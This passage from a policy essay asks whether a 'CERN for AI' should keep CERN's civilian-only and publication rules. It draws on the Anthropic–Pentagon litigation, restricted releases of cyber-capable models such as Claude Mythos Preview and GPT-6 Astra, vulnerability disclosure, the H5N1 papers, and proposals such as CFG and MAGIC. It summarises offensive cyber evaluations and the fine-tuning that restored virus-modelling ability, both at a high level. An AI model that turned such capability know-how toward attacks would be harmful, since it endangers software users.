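The two courts disagree less about the facts than their rulings suggest. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model the department is already running. The majority in Washington was worried about the next model, because Anthropic decides how to train it. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, but the two courts did reach different conclusions about retaliation.

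The Washington ruling weakens the position of any American supplier with a civilian-only rule. CERN's rule depends on the purpose of its work, but under the majority's reading a supplier's good purpose is no defence if its product might not do what the armed forces want. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, quotes the company as arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The company's argument may go too far, since the department must still find a risk to national security, but the majority did accept the supplier's openly declared limit as part of the evidence for such a risk.

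*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

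### What a treaty organisation would have that Anthropic lacked

A treaty organisation usually has immunity from the courts and orders of its host state, as CERN does in France and Switzerland. A host that wanted the organisation's AI model for its army could not lawfully use a statute like the Defense Production Act to take it. Anthropic had no such immunity. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, but the company could not have counted on that when it refused.

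On the other hand, Anthropic could go to court, and it won in California. Its free-speech claim relied on the US Constitution, which would probably not protect an international laboratory in Geneva. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment. If the United States punished such a laboratory for refusing military work, the laboratory would have to rely on diplomacy and any means its treaty provided for settling disputes.

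Having several governments as members would help more. The US government was Anthropic's customer and regulator, and it also punished the company. In an organisation like CERN, where each member has one vote, a defence minister who wanted to drop the military exclusion would have to persuade the other governments. Anthropic's managers had to decide within three days of Hegseth's ultimatum, whereas a treaty amendment would take months or years. The delay would protect the rule against a sudden demand, but not if all the members changed their minds.

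The organisation would not need defence revenue either, but it would matter more that a laboratory funded by its members has no customers to lose. The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, while the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 because the wider ban threatened its business with everyone who worked for the government. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm.

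An international AI laboratory that did no military work would still need suppliers. Hegseth's announced ban covered any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military, which would include many companies that sell chips, servers and cloud computing. If such a ban were lawful, a government could use it to cut off a laboratory that had never sold anything to an army. Lin found that the law Hegseth had used gave him no such power, but the United States can still use export controls to stop sales of advanced chips abroad.

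Future chips could increase this dependence. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* describes proposals for chips that report their location and can be switched off remotely. Existing chips lacked these features, which the think tank expected to take a lot of money and time to develop. It wanted authorities to be able to find dangerous uses of computing power without restricting every sale. With such chips, a government could withdraw its permission even after an international laboratory had received them. The US government attached intrusive export conditions to CERN's Cray, but it could not switch the machine off remotely.

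The host state would also keep a lot of influence despite the organisation's immunity, because a large AI laboratory needs electricity, staff visas and police protection. A host at war might seize the computers and argue about the treaty afterwards. CERN's hosts have never had a military reason to do that, because an army could do little with a particle collider. Two host states, as at CERN, might make seizure harder, but only if neither side of the border held everything needed to run the model.

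The pressure hardest to resist would probably come from the organisation's members. Governments that had paid for a frontier model would want to use it, and some would want their armed forces to use it. If the organisation gave each member a copy of the weights in return for a promise to use them only for civilian purposes, it would face the same problems as Meta, whose weights an army already held, and Anthropic, which could not see how a customer used its model. It would also struggle to punish a member that broke the promise, since that member would help fund the organisation and vote on its budget.

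The organisation could instead keep the weights and let members use the model only on its own computers. It could then record what they did and refuse military requests, which neither Meta nor Anthropic was able to do. Some military use would still go undetected, because a request to find flaws in software need not reveal who wants them or why. This arrangement would also conflict with a publication rule that covered weights, even if the model was safe to release. If the organisation released the weights, it could still refuse to do military work itself, as CERN does, but it would have to accept that armies would use the model.

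## AI results judged too dangerous to publish

An AI institution might withhold its models' weights to keep them from armies, but some results would be dangerous in the hands of almost anyone. CERN's publication rule has no exception for such results. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this problem in 2026, when each trained a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

### The tests behind the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

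Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. The model finds vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. It also writes exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to write exploits as one of the company's main reasons for restricting the release.

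*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. One test measured how often models could turn already fixed flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran each model on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control, in ten fully updated programs.

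The researchers also looked for unreported flaws. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. This last result matters most for a decision about release, because a lack of skill would no longer stop many attackers.

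Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, so independent tests are valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a particular skill. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

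The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site.

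That last result soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. An institution that tested a model once before deciding whether to publish it could therefore be relying on an outdated result within weeks, even if the model's name stayed the same.

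### Who got Mythos Preview and what Anthropic published

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

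On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company opened a scheme with three tiers of access, and security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work.

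Anthropic published a good deal about the model while withholding the model itself. It released a long system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, to inform the release of later models. It also described its testing methods and gave full details of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. If model weights count as apparatus rather than results, a laboratory bound by CERN's publication rule could probably have done much the same. But the flaws were certainly results, and Carlini and colleagues had to withhold details of over 99% of those they had found because nobody had fixed them yet.

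### Publishing software flaws after a delay

Security researchers already handle such results through coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, give them a fixed time to repair it, and then publish. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report for years while attackers found the same flaw. The usual limit is 90 days. In April Anthropic promised to reveal its findings no later than 135 days after reporting them.

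Delaying publication to protect the people who use the software fits CERN's publication rule fairly well, because Article II sets no deadline. The delay is also much shorter than CERN's five-year delay for collider data, which protects the researchers' head start.

Anthropic lets outsiders check part of what it is withholding by publishing a hash of each finding. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work back from the code to the document, but changing even one word would change the code. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not altered the text. The hash does not show that the flaw was real or serious. It also does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, since the dates in the company's list come from its own records.

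Anthropic's dashboard of reported flaws suggests that the delay has worked poorly so far. On 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects, of which maintainers had fixed 97, according to a copy of the figures posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629. The share with a known fix had risen only from about 6% to 12%. These totals include flaws found by other Claude models, but not everything that the Glasswing partners found and fixed in their own software.

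False alarms probably explain little of the backlog. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, though Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without that check. Finding flaws has become much faster than checking, reporting and fixing them. As early as May, the initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described these steps as the limit on progress.

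In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of fixes and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, pointed out in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. Anthropic has since published many more, so Schneier's objection is weaker than it was. But a laboratory that asks the public to accept temporary secrecy has to meet its own deadlines, or outsiders will have little reason to believe the secrecy is temporary.

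Anthropic plans to shorten the wait. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 30 days to fix the most serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, starting with reports made in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a fix exists, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws with their own AI. But they will be hard on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have so far fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws.

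The Glasswing partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, and critics complained that this could leave smaller organisations open to attack, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators privately wanted wider sharing too. Anthropic then let partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. It told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. Organisations with early access to a dangerous result may therefore have their own reasons to keep it from everyone else.

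### GPT-6 Astra: releasing the model but restricting its cyber functions

OpenAI released its Astra model to the public but held back the model's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, warned before the release that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without human direction at every stage.

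Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. A perfect score shows that a model is very capable, but not how far its ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also tested Astra on a newer internal set of 20 flaws, and it is reporting two previously unknown flaws to the maintainers of the affected software. Twenty flaws is a small sample, so the designation also depended on OpenAI's judgment. In August the company had cited expert assessments as well as test results.

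OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. The testers include organisations that protect critical infrastructure, companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme and the US government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains publicly what the Critical level means. Astra's system card outlines OpenAI's internal precautions, such as encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring everything it does.

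OpenAI's approach gives the public more than Anthropic's did, because anyone can use Astra for ordinary work. It also depends on safeguards that can distinguish attack from defence. In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Outsiders can test OpenAI's safeguards by trying to bypass them, but a successful attacker has no reason to report the result.

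Choosing testers would be harder for an international institution barred from military work than it was for OpenAI. A government needs to know about software flaws to protect its own networks, but its intelligence agencies may use the same flaws to break into other countries' networks. Instead of giving a government the tool, the institution could offer to search the government's software and report only the flaws it finds there. This would be slower, but it would keep the institution from equipping a military cyber unit.

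### 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model

A laboratory can have reasons other than danger to publish results without the model that produced them. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The results posed no obvious danger. CERN similarly publishes its measurements without giving away its accelerators.

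Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A mathematician can verify such a proof without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. Specialists have to read the arguments for results without Lean proofs themselves, and OpenAI warned that those results might contain errors.

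The manuscripts contain much less information about the model. To judge its ability, outsiders would need to know how many problems it tried, how often it failed, how much help it received and how the company chose what to publish. They could not rerun the model to find out. OpenAI would meet a duty to publish theorems, but not a duty to let other scientists repeat its work.

Outsiders had nearly the opposite problem with Mythos Preview. AISI could measure the model's ability directly, but the public could not check most of the flaws the model had found. A laboratory that does not release its weights could both publish results in a form that people can check without the model and give an independent institute enough access to test the model itself. This would be much better than relying on the laboratory's own account, but it would not replace open weights, because the institute's staff would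 decide which questions to ask.

### The dispute over two bird-flu papers

Biologists had already tried to publish a hazardous result selectively. Grinbaum and Adomaitis use work on H5N1 as an example of dual-use research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper on this work to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

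In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this advice. Public-health researchers needed some of those details, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in viruses circulating among birds, so the government proposed to share the full papers with people who had a legitimate reason to see them. The editor of *Science* made his co-operation depend heavily on a clear plan for sharing them.

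Nobody managed to produce a system for sharing the full papers only with selected scientists. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people in Geneva, including the researchers, representatives of the journals and officials from affected countries. They could not agree on who would hold the full papers, who would decide which scientists could read them, or what would happen if a reader passed them on. Health officials wanted the information urgently, and an international system would have taken too long to set up. The meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

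Selective sharing was also politically sensitive. Countries where bird flu was spreading had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories and expected to share in the benefits. A system run from Washington might have denied their scientists information derived partly from those samples. American export rules made selective sharing awkward too, because they exempt basic research largely on the condition that researchers are free to publish it.

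The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers. It now supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made the risks clearer, and members had heard more about how the findings could help to monitor the virus. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to get the government out of a difficult situation rather than to weigh the risks properly. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

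The reversal is poor evidence that the papers were safe. The board changed its advice partly because it had better information and partly because the middle option had failed, leaving only full publication or none.

The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal as an export of controlled technology and required a licence, which it granted in April 2012. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013 and rejected the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. An AI institution in Europe could be bound to publish a result and still need a government's permission to send it abroad, unless the institution's treaty exempted it from export controls.

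AI developers can restrict access more easily than the flu researchers could. Someone who has read a paper can pass it on, but a Glasswing partner uses a model that stays on servers Anthropic or its cloud providers control, so the company can end that access. Anthropic also chose the partners without needing agreement from other countries. An international institution could end access in the same way, but its members would have to agree on who could use a restricted model, and they would probably argue about the same things as the people in Geneva.

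### Biological models trained without dangerous data

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model is safe to publish. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot does text. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They then published the weights, the code and the training data, so Evo 2 would satisfy even a broad reading of CERN's publication rule.

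The omission worked at first. In its developers' tests, Evo 2 did about as badly as chance at predicting how mutations would affect proteins in human viruses. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and genetic sequences of many viruses are public. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller version of Evo 2 extra training on 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at modelling related viruses it had not seen.

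The recovered ability was modest, however. The researchers had left the Covid-19 virus out of the extra training, then tested whether the model could recognise variants of it that evade the immune system. The model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That ability falls far short of designing a dangerous virus, but it means that leaving out data makes misuse harder rather than impossible, and a more capable model might recover more.

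Results for language models are somewhat more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering did not weaken their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so the approach would protect the public less if users could connect the model to a search engine.

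Leaving data out of training is a much less promising way to limit cyber capability. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not deliberately train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer can leave out viral genomes and still have a useful biology model, but removing the knowledge needed to attack software would also remove much of what makes a model good at writing and repairing software.

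### How long withholding lasts

Withholding a model only helps until someone else releases a similar one. Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models in general, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so it seems to have narrowed.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, would appear between early August and early November. One comparable to Astra, released on 3 September, would appear between early January and early April 2027. The lag figures are averages and both models are unusual, so the true dates could be quite different. Anthropic's own forecast was later. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months,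 between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

The lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded that trend, so the difference may have been larger in the spring.

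Other closed models can catch up sooner. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same rate as the first version of Mythos Preview, and AISI had published that result by May. This matters less than an open-weight release, since OpenAI can monitor its users, but Anthropic's decision still kept the ability rare for only a short time.

Two things could make the lag longer. Developers of open-weight models often learn from the answers of leading closed models, which is hard to do when only a few hundred organisations may use a model. Governments might also stop companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models. But the lag exists partly because leading developers do not release their weights. If an international institution built one of the world's best models and published it, everyone would have it that day.

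An institution acting alone can therefore expect little more than a few months from secrecy. CERN's five-year delay would be 9 to 15 times as long as the estimated lag on cyber tasks. Well before it ended, attackers could be using somebody else's model while researchers still waited for the institution's. The carbon measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940 suggests that a few months can still be valuable, but only if someone uses them. By 2 November, almost seven months after the Mythos announcement, nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix.

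### When withholding is justified

The best argument for openness in these cases is that it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Schneier could not judge Anthropic's claims without the details, and mathematicians can judge OpenAI's model only by the work OpenAI chose to release. If researchers had the weights, they could measure a model's abilities themselves and look for dangers its developer had missed. AISI can do some of this for a restricted model, but few institutes have such access, and a developer may be able to withdraw it.

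Openness also helps defenders who have not been given access to restricted models. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. A small hospital without access cannot use the model to protect itself, though it benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software the hospital runs.

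The economic benefits of open weights are plausible but harder to measure. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy. That figure is for open science in general, and the report acknowledges that direct evidence about open-weight models is limited.

The case for restriction starts from the fact that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is published, whereas a developer that restricts a harmless one by mistake can release it a month later. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release dangerous models carelessly. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it random input. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers,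 but they are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison partly supports openness, because wide availability made fuzzers so useful to defenders.

CFG proposes making models open in proportion to the evidence that they are safe. This is sensible for a single developer, but CFG points out that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. The developer that tests most carefully then loses the benefits of release, and its restraint protects the public only briefly.

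Delaying publication is useful mainly when people can use the time to reduce the danger. Coordinated disclosure works well for software flaws because the maintainer can fix them, and publication does little harm once most users have installed the fix. Human immune systems can't be fixed in 90 days, so a fixed delay would suit a dangerous biological result badly unless it gave health agencies time to prepare a vaccine or improve monitoring. A model's weights are harder still, because they combine thousands of abilities and there is no single fix to wait for.

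An AI institution could keep CERN's publication rule for most of its work and add a narrow exception for hazardous results. To withhold a result, it should have to name the possible harm, say who will use the delay to reduce that harm, and set a date when the secrecy ends unless a review extends it. Meanwhile, it could publish its test scores and a hash of the withheld material. The exception would usually cover software flaws for a few months. It might cover some biological results and the weights of the most capable models for much longer, but the institution would have to justify the secrecy again at each review.

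Governments may also intervene in such decisions. Anthropic reports that the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A treaty could reduce the risk of sudden orders like this by specifying in advance who decides and how members can appeal. The bird-flu dispute is a good reason to set up the access system early, since the people who met in Geneva had to design one while two finished papers awaited publication.

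## How proposals for a CERN for AI treat the two rules

The most detailed proposals for a CERN for AI would include an access system from the start, but they contain very little about military work. CERN's ban depends on the purpose of the research, whereas access under these proposals would depend mostly on which people and governments the institution can trust with the research.

### Two tiers of security

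In *CERN for AI* (2024), written for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a European institution that would try to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. They estimate that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with about 200,000 of Nvidia's newest AI processors and 3,000 staff.

Under one proposal, the laboratory would divide its research into two tiers, using a scale that RAND drew up for AI companies. The scale matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker.

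| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' rough budget | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Lower |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Lower |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million | Upper |
| 4 | Leading hacking agencies in their standard operations | $10 million | Upper |
| 5 | The best hacking agencies in their top-priority operations | $1 billion | Perhaps later |

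Most of the research would be in the lower tier, where outsiders could collaborate and companies could join as partners. This research would include practical uses of AI and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Even in this open tier, some products would run on closed models that customers could only license or use remotely.

The upper tier would contain models whose abilities pass danger thresholds like those AI companies set for themselves. It would also house a unit that collects reports of AI risks and passes them to the relevant authorities, and some defensive technology programmes that use sensitive information, such as automated cybersecurity, spotting disinformation and gathering intelligence.

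The proposed security may be too weak. Juijn and colleagues expect attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million, but their immediate priority for protecting model weights is security level 3, which should stop only the cheaper attacks. They want staff checks to meet level 4, and they expect to need level 5 or a third tier as the models become more valuable. Until then, the institution could withhold a dangerous model from the public and still lose it to a foreign intelligence agency.

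### Three scenarios for releasing weights

Juijn and colleagues do not propose a fixed rule on releasing weights. They describe three scenarios instead:

- **Open models keep up with the best closed ones.** The institution would build on other developers' models rather than duplicate them. It would still have to decide whether to publish its improvements, which hostile states could use.
- **New models turn out to be dangerous.** If evidence showed that the next generation could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, governments should restrict open release. The institution would then build its own advanced models in the upper tier and keep smaller models in the lower one.
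- **A mixture.** The institution would start with open models and close off its most capable research later.

The mixture is closest to the situation in 2026. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, but developers have restricted access to some models because of their cyber abilities. An institution founded now might therefore have to restrict access to part of its work almost immediately.

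This flexibility is sensible when the evidence is changing fast. But a country that joined because it wanted open models could end up paying for closed ones a few years later, without anyone having broken a rule.

### The 2025 blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations designed an organisation around these ideas in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Some programmes would be networks of universities and companies, modelled on ARPA (now DARPA), the US defence department's research agency. Others would use in-house teams. Upper-tier work would almost always be in-house, with very little outside collaboration. The blueprint's example of a sensitive subject is cybersecurity, where an advance in defence could also help an attacker.

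The institution would release its most advanced models in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous each model was. It would publish the weights of the safest models. If publishing a model's weights was too risky, it would license them to qualified companies in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run them for customers on its own computers.

Licensing is the weakest of these options. Every company with the weights would be another target for thieves, and the institution could not easily see how a company used them. Licensing would also give the institution a financial reason to call a model too dangerous to publish, because it could sell access to a withheld model but not to one that anyone could download. The board's national representatives would approve the safety rules, and their governments would gain from the income. A body with no stake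 in the revenue should make these decisions.

Juijn and colleagues propose that the founding members be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as full or partial members. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would get less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. A new country would be admitted to the upper tier only if it met strict cybersecurity standards, and perhaps standards on the rule of law and civil freedoms.

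### No ban on military work

Neither CFG text includes a rule against military work. Juijn and colleagues want AI to help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. They recommend ambitious projects in defensive technology and hold up DARPA as an example.

CERN's ban on military work would allow some of these projects. Software that protects a hospital's network is civilian even if an army later adopts it. An intelligence system built to meet a defence ministry's needs would clearly break the rule. Calling a project "defensive" does not settle whether the rule allows it, because military work can also be defensive.

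CFG's conditions for entering the upper tier concern security and political values, so they would not stop a full member from giving a model to its army. Members that breach the rules could lose their votes, access to sensitive technology or even membership. But *Building CERN for AI* gives unauthorised technology transfer and deliberate obstruction as examples of serious breaches, not military use.

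Most EU governments would probably welcome this freedom. Switzerland might not, because CFG's design would not meet the conditions of openness and civilian purpose that the Swiss set before joining CERN.

The legal form preferred by CFG, a think tank, would also give any civilian rule less protection than CERN's has. CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which governments and companies can share the costs. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, took this form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation normally takes years to set up. But EU governments could change the body's founding regulation by a qualified majority, while changing CERN's rule requires unanimity. If Horizon Europe funded the research, the programme's civil clause would apply for as long as the clause lasted, as it does to RAISE.

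### One closed developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a far more closed institution. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would make cloud companies block any training run outside MAGIC that used more than about 10²⁴ calculations. That limit was strict even in 2023, because by Juijn and colleagues' figure GPT-4, then a leading model, had used roughly ten times as many. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

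MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups, on computers cut off from the internet. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison and promise not to do similar work after they left. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal, with security clearances and closed facilities. It argues that MAGIC would allow democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but in practice voters would have to rely on a few officials with clearance.

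Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The public did not know what the United States was building, but Soviet spies inside the project sent details of the bomb to Moscow.

The proposal has no rule on military work by MAGIC itself. Its ban on development outside MAGIC would in principle stop armies from training their own frontier models, which goes further than CERN's Convention. However, cloud companies would do most of the early enforcement, and an army could avoid them by building its own computer centre. Controls on chip sales would do little to stop a member state that already had the chips.

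MAGIC would vet even its safety research before sharing it with member states. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues imagine its scientists learning to get a large model's abilities from a smaller, more controllable one. If MAGIC published the method, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

### An open public facility

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, wanted nearly the opposite. In 2023 it asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund an open-source research facility with at least 100,000 AI chips. Its petition on openPetition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), received 3,627 signatures.

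LAION's Christoph Schuhmann told Sifted that politicians and scientists should elect a board to run the facility. The board would quickly grant computing time to researchers who passed "basic security checks". He preferred this to laws slowing AI development, which he thought governments would struggle to enforce.

LAION's facility would satisfy even the broadest reading of CERN's publication rule. Its checks would control who used the machines but not who downloaded the finished models, so any army could use what the facility released.

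### A safety project and a network of laboratories

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines several possible bodies, two of which would do work similar to that of a CERN for AI. One of the two, the AI Safety Project, is modelled on CERN and ITER, an international fusion experiment, and would study how to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would publish its safety findings, but its members could own other valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

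The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it. It might have to exclude states likely to use AI "in non-peaceful ways". This condition is the closest any of the proposals comes to a ban on military work, but it applies to states rather than to the institution's own work. If "non-peaceful" covered all military use, the condition would exclude most of the countries able to pay for the Collaborative.

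Ho and colleagues also suggest offering membership to states that agree to restrict military AI. CERN never asked its members for anything similar. Such an agreement would limit military AI more than a ban covering one laboratory, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, has proposed a network of public laboratories instead of a single one. Hausenloy and colleagues cite him when they consider a version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. The laboratories could check one another's results even if they published nothing, but they would be harder to secure than one site, especially if each had a copy of the weights.

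The table compares the main designs.

| Proposal | Military work | Publication | Members | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | No ban; some defensive programmes in the upper tier | Open lower tier, closed upper tier | EU first, like-minded countries later | Security levels and entry tests |
| *Building CERN for AI* | No ban; sensitive dual-use work in-house | Publish, license or keep weights, depending on danger | EU and close partners; partial members later | Suspension, loss of access or expulsion |
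| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | No rule for MAGIC's own work | Staff vet research before sharing it, even with members | Open to all states, but few people see the research | Limits on computing power and chip sales |
| LAION's facility | Armies could use the open models | Open source | EU, four named countries and others willing to join | Elected board and basic checks on users |
| AI Safety Project, by Ho and colleagues | No rule | Safety findings public; members may own other inventions | Probably led by the US and Britain at first; broad later | Internal review and limits on who sees what |
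| Frontier AI Collaborative, by Ho and colleagues | May exclude states with non-peaceful aims | Controlled access to models | States that accept the controls | Entry conditions |

### Keeping an open and a closed division

CFG's two tiers would let an institution publish most of its work while keeping dangerous models secret. Allied countries could join both tiers. A rival such as China could at best join the open one, and would have little reason to pay for research it could read for free. The institution would have to offer rivals something else, such as computing time or posts for their scientists.

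Outsiders could check the open division by reading its papers, but they could not check the closed division this way. The closed division would also weaken the glass-house argument for the whole institution, because secret projects would be normal there, while at CERN one would be a scandal. Member governments could send inspectors with security clearance, but some of those governments might want the closed division to work for their armies.

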